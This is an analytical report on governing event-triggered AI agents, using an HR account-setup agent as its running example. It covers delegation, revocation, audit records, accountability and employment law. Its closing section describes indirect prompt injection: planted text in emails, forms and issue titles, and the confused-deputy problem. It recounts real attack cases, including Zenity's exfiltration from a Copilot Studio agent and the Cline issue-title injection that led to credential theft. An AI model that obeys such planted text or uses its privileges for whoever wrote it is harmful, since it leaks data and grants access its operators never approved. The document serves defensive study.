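In Ibrahim and Li's use case, the system records the delegation when a user prompts the agent. In an event-triggered run, however, there is no prompt, so someone has to delegate beforehand. The clerk cannot do so, because the clerk has no right to create accounts. If the administrator delegates until 31 December, the agent meets every condition for the mistaken record, all 400 imported records and the rehire. Ibrahim and Li's proof therefore guarantees that a human who could have taken the action delegated to the agent, but that human need not have known about any of these records.

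The opposing view is that an organisation can grant an agent authority of its own, as Workday's ambient mode does. The argument for this is that an administrator's right to create accounts comes with the job, so the company can also attach that right to a role filled by software. A company might even want only the agent to create accounts, so that no employee can make one for a friend. Ibrahim and Li's rules don't allow this, because they require at least one human to hold any permission that an agent inherits.

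A company decides things only through people, so if nobody can say who decided to give the agent its authority, "the company authorised it" means little more than that the permission exists. The organisational view fits the new-starter agent better, but only if the grant records who made the decision, in what role and within what limits. For an agent that reads one employee's mailbox, delegation from that employee is the more natural basis.

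### Where an event fits in the principal hierarchy

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in a "principal hierarchy" of five layers. A principal is any entity whose authority, identity or accountability matters to a tool call. Authority should narrow as it passes down the layers.

| Layer | Principal | In the new-starter example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Nobody made a request; the new employee is the data subject |
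| 1 | Operator or deployer | The company, which configured the agent and gave it credentials |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans the work | The new-starter agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents | None, unless the agent hands part of the work to another |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The personnel system, the directory and the ordering system |

The review's worked examples of booking a flight and summarising a calendar begin with a user's request at Layer 0. An event starts elsewhere, and Surapani and colleagues' distinction between two graphs helps to locate it. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where information came from.

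In the provenance graph, the new employee's record comes from Layer 4, because the personnel system is a tool endpoint, which can supply untrusted content. In the delegation graph, the authority comes from the company at Layer 1, and the event only meets the company's condition for the agent to use that authority. A record can therefore determine which permitted actions the agent takes, but it should not be able to add to them.

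The definition of Layer 0 includes any human whose request, data, consent or role initiates or constrains the work. The new employee therefore belongs there, and the clerk might, though neither of them delegated anything. This is awkward because Surapani and colleagues describe Layer 0 as the source of legitimate authority, to which people should be able to trace every later action.

Elsewhere the paper is less strict, saying that a useful identity record names the "authorizing human or process". It also assesses Amazon Bedrock Agents, whose agents run under a role that belongs to the service. It rates the service's coverage of attribution as "substantial", although the record of a call contains no human sponsor. For an event-triggered run, the most natural reading is that the chain starts at Layer 1, with a named person who decided on the company's behalf.

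Surapani and colleagues also suggest that a single organisation with one agent and preconfigured tools can add explicit delegation and time limits later, because the chain of delegation is short. That seems to be poor advice for the new-starter agent, which has a short chain but may run for years on a single decision.

### How standing authorisation goes stale

Token expiry offers little protection against outdated authorisation, because an agent can obtain a fresh token every hour under a decision that stopped making sense months ago. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for the wider problem of once-valid authority becoming stale, excessive or ambiguous as circumstances change.

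For example, in January the head of HR operations agrees that all finance staff should join a group called Finance-All, which gives access to travel forms and the canteen menu. By September the group also gives access to plans for an acquisition, although nobody has changed the agent. In another case, the agent's maker adds a tool in June that issues building passes, so the instruction to set up whatever the job requires now covers building access as well as accounts. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval, or a new definition of the agent's scope, whenever someone adds a tool.

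Shajari proposes recalculating an agent's authority as conditions change. A person or organisation first sets an upper limit on that authority. Software then works out the agent's current authority within that limit, using the company's policy and evidence that the agent is fit for the task. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present circumstances. Whenever the agent's authority changes, a version number called the authority epoch goes up by one.

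Shajari's main example is a trading agent that the company evaluated under certain market assumptions. A severe disruption can break those assumptions while the agent's model, tools and credentials stay the same. The software might then cut the agent's limits, require human approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. In the new-starter case, tests on 50 British records would still be valid after the company opened a German office, but they might not apply to records there. Until someone tests German records, the agent could prepare those accounts for a person to finish. The agent's authority can later rise again, up to the ceiling, without a new human decision. The ceiling is in effect the standing authorisation, so it is the part the business owner most needs to examine.

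The epoch matters when there is a delay between approval and action. Suppose the software approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. The agent's trading limit then shrinks, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still carry out the order, whereas one that checks the epoch would refuse it until it is fully authorised under epoch 42.

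Shajari tested an implementation with trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The scenarios covered cases where an agent loses and regains authority and where a local gateway refuses stale actions. Shajari claims only implementation-level evidence in one domain. For a company, the hard part is probably listing the assumptions behind an agent's authority. If nobody recorded that the tests covered only British records, the software will not respond when the German office opens.

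### Withdrawing authority while runs are in progress

Suppose the company had set no daily limit, and at ten past three someone notices that the import of 400 records was a mistake. They stop the agent, but this does not affect the 150 accounts it has already created, the 90 laptop orders it has sent to the supplier's queue or the emails it has scheduled for the employees' start dates.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop do not prove that the work has ended. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service accepted or attempted the cancellation, but the underlying work may continue. Revoking a token prevents its further use, but jobs that a service has already accepted may no longer need it. A program that has exited can leave timers and messages behind. Ibrahim and Li's scheme has a similar limit.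 Removing a delegation makes the agent's next access check fail, but a supplier that has already accepted an order may never make another check.

Zhu and Wang's procedure withdraws one root, meaning the original grant from which the agent's authority comes. It works like this:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the root, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut. The ledger also fixes the list of systems and messages that the procedure has to account for.
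2. Each system where an action takes effect, such as the directory or the ordering system, installs a fence. From then on it refuses any action that relies on the retired version.
3. Some actions may get through between the cut and the fence. The system that accepted them has to produce a receipt for each one.
4. Each system reports its unfinished work. Every message between systems needs a matching record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
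5. Work that has an independent authorisation can continue, but only after an explicit switch to that authorisation. If the ordering system is also handling laptops for an office move, those orders can survive.
6. A verifier returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on local software. In the central comparison, a program had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action still went through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. The system refused the action in both cases that used a cut and a fence. It also refused the action after a restart and when the action came from a program holding out-of-date data.

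All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker confirmed this and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately altered. But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and no outside service took part, so the results show only that the program follows its design, not how often late actions occur in real companies.

The procedure also depends on cooperation. If the laptop supplier cannot install a fence, answer queries or confirm what happened to an order, the verdict stays indeterminate. The procedure does not undo anything either, so the company would still have to disable the 150 accounts.

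### When one person writes the instructions and causes the event

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Before the agent, HR entered a new employee and IT created the account, so it took two people to invent an employee with access to the finance system. Shajari lists it among the controls that make trusting insiders tolerable, and suggests that software can reproduce it as independent approval.

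The agent replaces IT's half of the task with instructions that someone wrote months earlier. If the agent's maker can also write to the personnel system, perhaps to test the trigger, one person can do both halves. The maker, who may have permission for each step, could edit the instructions so that the agent adds anyone with a certain job title to the finance administrators' group, save a record for an invented employee with that title, and wait for the agent to create the account.

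Strict separation requires that nobody who can cause an event can also change the agent's instructions, tools or trigger. If the agent treats the notes field as instructions, the clerk, who seems able only to cause events, can in effect change the agent's instructions by typing in that field.

For the agent that investigates production exceptions, strict separation is hardly possible. The engineers who maintain the agent often also write the code it investigates, and any of them can make that code raise an exception with a message of their choice. The company can instead require a second person to approve changes to the agent's instructions. Ibrahim and Li allow group delegation, which is valid only if several people authorise it. The company could tie that approval to one version of the instructions, so that any edit suspends the agent until a second person signs the new version.

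The new-starter agent can also have a simpler safeguard. Personnel systems commonly record who created each entry. A fixed check outside the model can compare that name with the list of people in W and send any match to a colleague before the run starts. This check would miss two people working together, or a maker who uses someone else's login, but manual account creation had those weaknesses too.

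## Who answers for the result, and can the decision be reconstructed?

The new-starter agent can give someone access to payroll without any person having decided that it should, and afterwards the company may be unable to show who has to answer for it. This is the accountability gap. It involves three questions, and a company can settle one of them without getting any closer to the others:

- Which software acted?
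- Why did it act that way?
- Which person or organisation must answer for the result and put right any harm?

Suppose that on 14 September an HR clerk saves a record for Jonas Weber, a new facilities assistant, and types in the notes field that he will help payroll with its office move. The agent creates his account and adds it to the Payroll-Staff group, whose members can see everyone's salary. An auditor notices this on 16 November.

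### What the logs record and omit

The auditor can probably find out which software acted. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations*, the audit log distinguishes an ambient agent operating alone from a delegate agent acting for a specific user. In this case the log would name the agent and no user, which is accurate because nobody asked for the account. But the clerk's name appears only in the history of the employee record, and the change to the payroll group appears in the directory's own log, so the auditor has to connect all three records.

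Finding out why the agent chose that group is harder. Workday offers reports on what an agent received and produced, but only for agents that Workday built. The data source for these reports covers the past 30 days, and the auditor is looking 63 days later. The auditor knows that the agent read the record, but cannot see what else it read or what it wrote unless the company exported the data in time.

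Datadog had a similar problem with its own agents. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs may capture an agent's final call to another system without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They recommend a trace that connects the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the identity that the receiving system authenticated. Datadog sells a product that does this, but the problem they describe isn't specific to that product.

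Recording everything that goes into and out of the model is still not enough to reconstruct what happened. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill, a kind of add-on, for the coding agent Claude Code. When Datadog's researchers reproduced it in a controlled test, its commands sent a login token to the attacker before the model received any text from the skill. The model later refused to run the skill, so a log of its inputs and outputs would include the refusal but not the theft.

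The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a closed-door workshop at which participants warned of a "traceability crisis". Current logging is designed on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action, while agents work across tools and organisations. Participants suggested "responsibility anchors", controls that keep an agent's actions traceable as it moves between systems. This seems achievable for the new-starter agent, because one company chooses nearly all the systems involved. It is much harder once the agent deals with a laptop supplier whose logs the company cannot see.

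### One complete record

To explain the payroll access, the auditor needs the event and its origin, the instructions in force at the time, the exact model, the material the agent read, the result of any policy check, and any human approval. For Jonas Weber's account, a complete record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Employee record 20417 created on 14 September at 16:02:11 |
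| Origin | An HR clerk's login, through the data-entry form and not a bulk import |
| Run | Run 88213, started by version 4 of the "new employee" trigger |
| Standing instructions | Version 12, in force since 3 August, with the names of the maker who edited it and the colleague who approved the edit |
| Model | Exact model, version and settings |
| Material read | The whole employee record, including the note about payroll, and the directory's list of groups as it stood at 16:02:20 |
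| Identity and permissions | The agent's own account, in ambient mode, with permission to create accounts and add them to groups |
| Proposed action | Create an account and add it to All-Staff, Facilities and Payroll-Staff |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 7 of the policy: all three groups are on the agreed list, and this is the day's third new starter |
| Approval | None for this account; the head of HR operations gave a standing authorisation that runs until 31 December |
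| Result | The directory confirmed the account and all three memberships at 16:02:31 |

From this record the auditor can tell that nobody had recently changed the instructions, the clerk did not ask for payroll access, and the policy check worked as designed. The check allowed any group on the agreed list, including payroll, whatever the employee's job. The company can fix the rule by tying each group to certain job titles, a fix that would be hard to work out from the directory's log alone.

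The note about the office move is probably why the model chose the payroll group, but the record doesn't prove it. Asking the model for its reasons produces an explanation that may not match the actual cause. A better test is to run the agent several times in a copy of the system, with and without the note. If it adds the payroll group in nine out of ten runs with the note and in none without it, the note very probably mattered. This test requires the same model version, instructions and list of groups, so the company needs to have kept or recorded all of them.

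Keeping track of the model is hard. Levine and colleagues report that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models, and that each version can respond differently to the same prompt. The other software that agents depend on also matters. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that can pass requests between applications and model providers. A list of models would not have shown which agents used those versions.

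The parts of the record are also stored in different places. The personnel system holds the event, the agent's platform holds the instructions and the model's output, a separate program may hold the policy decision, and the directory holds the result. The simplest way to join them is to include the run number in every call. Without it, an investigator has to match times and names, which may work for one new starter but becomes unreliable when the agent processes 400 imported records in an hour.

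Storage need not be a serious obstacle. System prompts, the fixed instructions at the start of each request, made up 69% of the input in the traces that Datadog analysed for its 2026 report on AI engineering. A company can store each version of these instructions once and refer to it by number. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the notes field may mention an employee's illness or a disciplinary matter. The company could limit who can open the stored text and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of it in the main log. The fingerprint shows whether someone has altered the text, but nobody can recover the text from it after deletion.

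The record for the agent that investigates production exceptions should identify the service and code version where the exception occurred, and any customer request that triggered it. The agent may also search thousands of log lines, which the monitoring system deletes after a few weeks. The record therefore has to include the results of each search as well as the query, or nobody will later be able to tell what the agent saw. But saving the results also copies any passwords they contain into the record.

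### Owners, sponsors and managers

A complete record can still leave the auditor with nobody to ring. Microsoft's Entra addresses this by attaching people to each agent identity. Microsoft distinguishes between three roles:

- Owners look after the technical side. They can change an agent's settings and credentials and appoint other owners. An agent does not have to have an owner.
- Sponsors answer for the agent's business purpose. They decide whether the company still needs the agent and can disable it, but they cannot change its settings. Each agent identity must have at least one sponsor.
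- Managers are the people an agent reports to in the organisation chart. They can request access for the agent's user account, but cannot change or delete the agent. This role is also optional.

For the new-starter agent, the head of HR operations would be a natural sponsor and the maker a natural owner. During a security incident, the sponsor may have to say whether the agent's behaviour was expected and authorise a response such as suspending it. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about who can re-enable an agent. One passage says sponsors can enable an agent, while another says only owners can re-enable one. A company should test whether sponsors can do this before an incident occurs.

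The sponsor field is easy to fill without anyone having accepted responsibility. If a signed-in user creates an agent identity through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft automatically makes that user the sponsor, unless the user holds one of the administrator roles for agents. A sponsor can also be a group, and every member then has the sponsor's rights. If the new-starter agent's sponsor is a group of 40 people in HR, the auditor has 40 names of people who may each assume that someone else is watching the agent.

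Entra has one mechanism that works even when the sponsor does nothing. A company can give an agent its permissions through an access package, a bundle of access rights that can have an expiry date. According to Microsoft, the sponsor receives notifications as that date approaches and can request an extension if the company's policy permits one. The request may then need approval. If the sponsor takes no action, the assignment expires and the agent loses that access.

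So if the head of HR operations ignores the messages in December, the new-starter agent can no longer create accounts in January. This is inconvenient for January's new employees, but it is safer than letting an agent keep its access because nobody remembered it. The mechanism covers only access that came through the package, so it does not remove, for example, rights that the agent gets by using its maker's login. A sponsor can also request an extension in a minute without looking at any of the accounts the agent created, so an extension request shows only that someone wants the agent to continue.

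When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft transfers the role to the sponsor's manager so that somebody always holds it. But the manager may know even less about the agent than the sponsor did. If the head of HR operations leaves, for example, her manager could become answerable for an agent he has never heard of.

### Is a sponsor answerable in more than name?

Suppose the head of HR operations is the sponsor and never saw Jonas Weber's account. She can still fairly answer for letting the agent add people to the payroll group without a check on their jobs, provided someone showed her the list of groups before she agreed. It would be much less fair to blame her for how a model read one note at 16:02 on a Monday, because she had no chance to prevent it and no reason to know it had happened.

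According to a George Mason University policy brief on AI agents (2026), the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber autonomous vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, was the point of escalation on paper but could not intervene in practice. The brief finds the same pattern in commercial uses of agents. It describes the result as an "accountability vacuum", with no clear responsible party, no obvious remedy and no regulatory framework. It attributes this partly to vendors marketing systems as autonomous when the systems depend on people who correct them out of sight.

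This can easily happen with account setup. Suppose an IT technician removes the agent's wrong group memberships every Friday and never reports them. The sponsor sees a year without incidents and extends the agent's access, without the technician, the only person who knows how often the agent gets it wrong, having any say in the decision.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, takes the more optimistic view that a company can assign responsibility before the agent starts. It wants each deployment to have named owners for five decisions:

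- what the agent's role is
- how much authority it gets
- whether the company accepts the risk
- who supervises actions with serious consequences
- who approves changes to the agent's abilities, access or setting

The deployment owner, who defines what the agent is for, remains accountable for its outcomes in the workflow. An on-call operations owner supervises the live agent and steps in when it exceeds its limits. A risk owner approves the agent's original authority and any expansion of it. A written authorisation records all of this, along with the controls, test evidence and review dates. Before release, the company must test that it can pause the agent and revoke its access, and rehearse how staff will escalate a problem.

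This answers much of the George Mason objection, because the people with the titles also get the power to act. An Entra sponsor who became one by default has much less power. The comparison with the safety driver is also limited, because the driver had moments to react, whereas a sponsor has months to change the rules, check a sample of accounts or switch the agent off. A sponsor can therefore be answerable for a class of actions without having seen each one, but only if she regularly gets information about the results. With 12 new starters a week, she could read a list of accounts with unusual groups in a few minutes.

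The Forum's scheme could still spread responsibility thinly. After the payroll mistake, the engineers might blame the risk owner who approved the list of groups, and the risk owner might blame the HR specialists who said which access was normal. But because the deployment owner is accountable for the outcome, the auditor at least knows where to start. The World Economic Forum based its playbook on working groups, workshops and interviews, so the playbook records what practitioners recommend. It doesn't show that companies with named owners have fewer bad outcomes or correct them faster.

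Naming an employee also settles responsibility only inside the company. If someone misuses the salary data, the people harmed will normally hold the employer responsible, whoever the sponsor was. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable to the customer. A company that blames its new-starter agent would be making much the same argument, although the case was a small claim about misleading information and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

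Responsibility is less clear when several companies contributed to the harm. The employer wrote the instructions, one vendor supplied the model and another supplied the connector to the directory. Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology workshop noted that negligence law relies on ideas such as foreseeability and the reasonable person, which are hard to apply when human intent is one factor among many. The group favoured assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even without proof that it was careless. Each company could then price its risk. But platforms that bear the liability will restrict what agents can do.

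### Which HR events does the law reach?

Existing laws apply to some of what an HR agent might do, but whether they apply depends more on the effect of the action than on how the run started. The table gives the most natural reading of four of these laws, which cover quite different events, and assumes that the person or company is in the relevant jurisdiction.

| HR event | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, employment rules | California SB 947 | US electronic transactions act, section 14 |
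|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent creates a standard account | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |
| Agent orders a laptop from a supplier | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent rejects a job applicant | Yes, if no person has a real say | Yes | No | No |
| Employer dismisses someone because of an agent's output | Yes, if no person has a real say | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent closes an account after a manager has decided on a dismissal | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |

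#### GDPR, Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

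The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so an agent that rejects candidates as soon as their applications arrive is a clear case. Creating a standard email account has no comparable effect. But Article 22 might apply if the agent refused to set up an account for a new employee in the German office and she could not start work or get paid as a result. The difficulty would then be showing that no person took a real part in the refusal. The record of approvals is the obvious evidence for this.

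#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use. As adopted in 2024, its list covers systems for selecting candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance. The list does not include setting up accounts according to job title. An agent that lowers an employee's performance score after a missed deadline is much closer to the uses listed.

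Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding the output or stopping the system. Article 26 requires deployers, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The oversight requirement is more demanding than filling in Entra's sponsor field, because a sponsor needs no training.

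Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them. For a high-risk agent, a data source that covers only 30 days would probably not be enough on its own.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

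#### California's law on dismissal and discipline

California's governor approved SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate. The employer must also give the employee a written notice and, on request, a description of the employee's own data that the system used.

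National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily" and predicts litigation over the term. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

Jonas Weber's new account therefore falls outside SB 947. The law also excludes "identity and access management tools", although nobody has yet tested whether that phrase covers an agent that interprets free text. The exclusion may matter more when an agent removes access. Suppose a security alert triggers an agent that labels an employee's downloads as data theft, and HR dismisses him mainly because of that label. A person would have to corroborate the label because the employer used it to dismiss someone, even though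 the run began as a security matter.

Audit records matter here because the burden of proof shifts to the employer once someone has shown that it used such a system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would also have let workers sue for damages.

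#### Contracts that no person reviewed

Only the laptop order involves the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. Under Minnesota's version of section 14 (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Arizona's wording is nearly identical (Arizona Legislature, *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*).

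Under section 14, if the new-starter agent orders 400 laptops from a supplier's automated shop, the company can't escape the contract simply because no employee looked at the order. The section also covers an agent dealing with a person, such as a sales clerk at the supplier who knows that accepting the order will complete the deal. It leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, so the company might still argue that the order was a mistake the supplier should have noticed.

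The drafters' official comments, in a copy from the Nevada System of Higher Education (2020), describe an electronic agent as a tool and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

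The act does not cover the payroll mistake because, according to the comments, a transaction needs at least two persons and the act excludes unilateral acts. When the company's agent changes the company's own directory, there is no other party. The act does cover internal audit records that relate to a transaction, which include the company's record of the laptop order but not its record of Jonas Weber's group memberships.

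## How can text inside an event take control of the agent?

The note about payroll's office move probably put Jonas Weber in the payroll group, although the clerk who typed it meant no harm. Someone who wanted payroll access could write such a note deliberately. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. The attacker can do this without a login if they have some other way to add text to that material.

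### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a program looks up a surname in a database, it can send the command and the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as a value, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The agent's software joins the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the event payload into one long sequence of tokens (word fragments). The model continues the sequence, and its output may include a tool call. Markers show which parts came from the operator and which came from elsewhere, and developers train models to give the operator's parts priority, so attacks fail more often. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, this defence relies on the model to resist the text that might mislead it, and a model's behaviour is probabilistic.

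A Copilot Studio event payload can mix the author's instructions with outside content. The default instruction to use a changed row's content does not distinguish between using a phone number in the row and obeying a sentence in it. The author fixes the set of available actions, but any text in the payload can influence which of them the model chooses. Microsoft's statement that agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions" is therefore true of the set of actions, but not of the choice among them.

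The company wants the agent to act on some requests in the notes field, such as the one about the Lisbon project, so telling it to ignore them all would not solve this neatly. The model has to separate legitimate requests from illegitimate ones, usually without any reliable sign of who wrote them.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. The standard example is much older than AI agents. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the file because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there.

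The new-starter agent is in the same position as the compiler. If new employees fill in part of their own record through an online form with a box for "anything we should know", text in that box could lead the agent to add an employee's account to the payroll group. The directory checks the agent's permissions, which allow this change.

An outsider has no permissions in the company, so the outsider's reach is R, the set of actions that someone can bring about by writing to a record. If the record has a free-text field, the cautious assumption is again that R = A, meaning that the outsider may be able to do anything the agent can.

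The access an attacker gains by planting text in an event depends on whose permissions the agent uses. In delegate mode, the attacker can use at most the permissions that the user and the agent both have (U ∩ A). In ambient mode, the limit is all of the agent's permissions (A). If the agent runs on its maker's credentials, the limit is whatever part of the maker's access the agent's tools expose.

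### Genuine events with hostile text

Companies often verify that an event is genuine. A common method for webhooks is a signature based on a secret key that both systems hold:

1. The sending system calculates a code from the message and the key, and attaches the code to the message.
2. The receiving system repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
3. If the two codes match, the message came from a system that holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way.

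Checking the event's signature stops an outsider from sending invented personnel events to the new-starter agent, but it does not establish who wrote the notes field. If an employee types hostile text into the form and the personnel system forwards it, the signature is valid and covers the hostile text too. Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that a secure channel between agents proves which agent is calling, but not that anyone authorised it to do this task on the original user's behalf.

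Outside text can also come to look internal. One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that uses incoming emails to fill new rows in Dataverse tables, and a new Dataverse row is one of the events that can start another agent. If a company connects the two, text from a stranger's email can reach the second agent in a row that the company's own agent added to the company's own database. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent like a worm. An instruction can spread this way even if every step is authenticated. Surapani and colleagues also cite evidence that text planted in an agent's memory can be more effective than a direct attack, because the model treats it as established context.

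It is therefore more useful to ask who can write to each field than which system sent the event.

| Field | Who can usually write to it | How it can reach an event-triggered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone who has the address | A new message starts the run |
| Web form for sales enquiries | Anyone on the internet | The form creates a record, which starts the run |
| Support ticket | Customers, and sometimes anyone | A new ticket starts the run |
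| CV or covering letter | Job applicants | Recruitment software copies the text into a record |
| Title of an issue on a public code project | Anyone with an account on the site | A new issue starts the run |

An issue is a bug report or request that someone posts to a software project. Error messages can also contain text from outside sources, which affects the agent that investigates production exceptions.

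Several of these routes have been demonstrated. *AgentFlayer*, published by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, summarises attacks that include tickets in the issue tracker Jira that reached the coding tool Cursor, and support cases in Salesforce, a system for managing customers and sales. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that an internet search found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents. Many of them presumably answer people in chats, so this is not a count of the agents an outsider could start with an event.

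### What the missing user changes

An attacker's email or form can itself be the event that triggers the agent, which lets the attacker choose when the agent reads the planted text. The attacker can start a run at three in the morning, or just before another automated job that depends on the agent's output. In a chat, the agent reads planted text only when a user's question causes it to, and the attacker may not know when or whether that will happen.

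The attacker can also try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a filter and the model's training together stop 98% of attempts, so that *p* is 0.02. An attacker who sends 50 emails then has a 64% chance of success, and one who sends 150 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and improve their odds, while a company that notices the first few attempts can block the sender. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality, but not for irreversible actions.

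An attacker can learn about an agent most easily when it replies. In Zenity's attack on an email agent, the researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its tools and knowledge sources (the files it could consult). They used those names in later messages.

Finally, no user is watching the run. A chat user who asked for a summary of a sales lead might wonder why the answer mentions other customers, but in an unattended run the same clue goes into an activity log that someone has to open. ForcedLeak (below) shows that a user's presence is not strong protection either.

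### Attacks in which the event started the run

Security companies and news reports often call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The agent's run may still have started with a question from a person, so the table sorts six cases by whether it did.

| Case | Where the text entered | What started the run |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio email agent, 2025 | An email | The email |
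| Cline's issue triage, 2026 | The title of an issue | The new issue |
| ShareLeak, 2026 | A SharePoint form | Probably the submitted form |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | A web form for sales leads | An employee's question |
| PipeLeak, 2026 | A public form for sales leads | An employee's request |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | Probably a user's question |

#### The Copilot Studio email agent

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a copy of a customer service agent. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had showcased it. According to Zenity Labs, McKinsey had set up the original to react to any email. The copy had a file listing which employee looked after which customer, and it was connected to Salesforce.

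The researchers emailed the agent and told it to send the file back. The complete file arrived within seconds. It had only about ten rows, but the researchers estimate that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another email made the agent look up customer records in Salesforce and send as many as would fit in one message, and no employee did anything in either attack.

Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. The researchers' original messages stopped working. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that filters out injected prompts. They argue that attackers will find other wordings, but the article does not demonstrate one that works, and Zenity sells protection against such attacks. The attack was on a simplified copy, so it shows what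 this kind of set-up allowed, not that anyone stole McKinsey's data.

#### Cline's issue triage

The Cline case involved a live system and an actual theft. Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job that ran Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue in the project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the job, which copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

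In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), found that instructions in a title could make Claude install attacker-controlled software. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline was using, did so in every test he ran on a copy of the project. Newer models may behave differently.

The triage job could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or read the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version every night. Software running in the triage job could push the legitimate files out of the cache and replace them. The nightly job would then load the replacements, which could steal the publishing credentials. Because of how the publishing sites assign rights, these credentials also worked for publishing the versions that ordinary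 users install.

Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent several later messages, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of software packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so the company believed it had finished. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. Rizwan reports that the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data.

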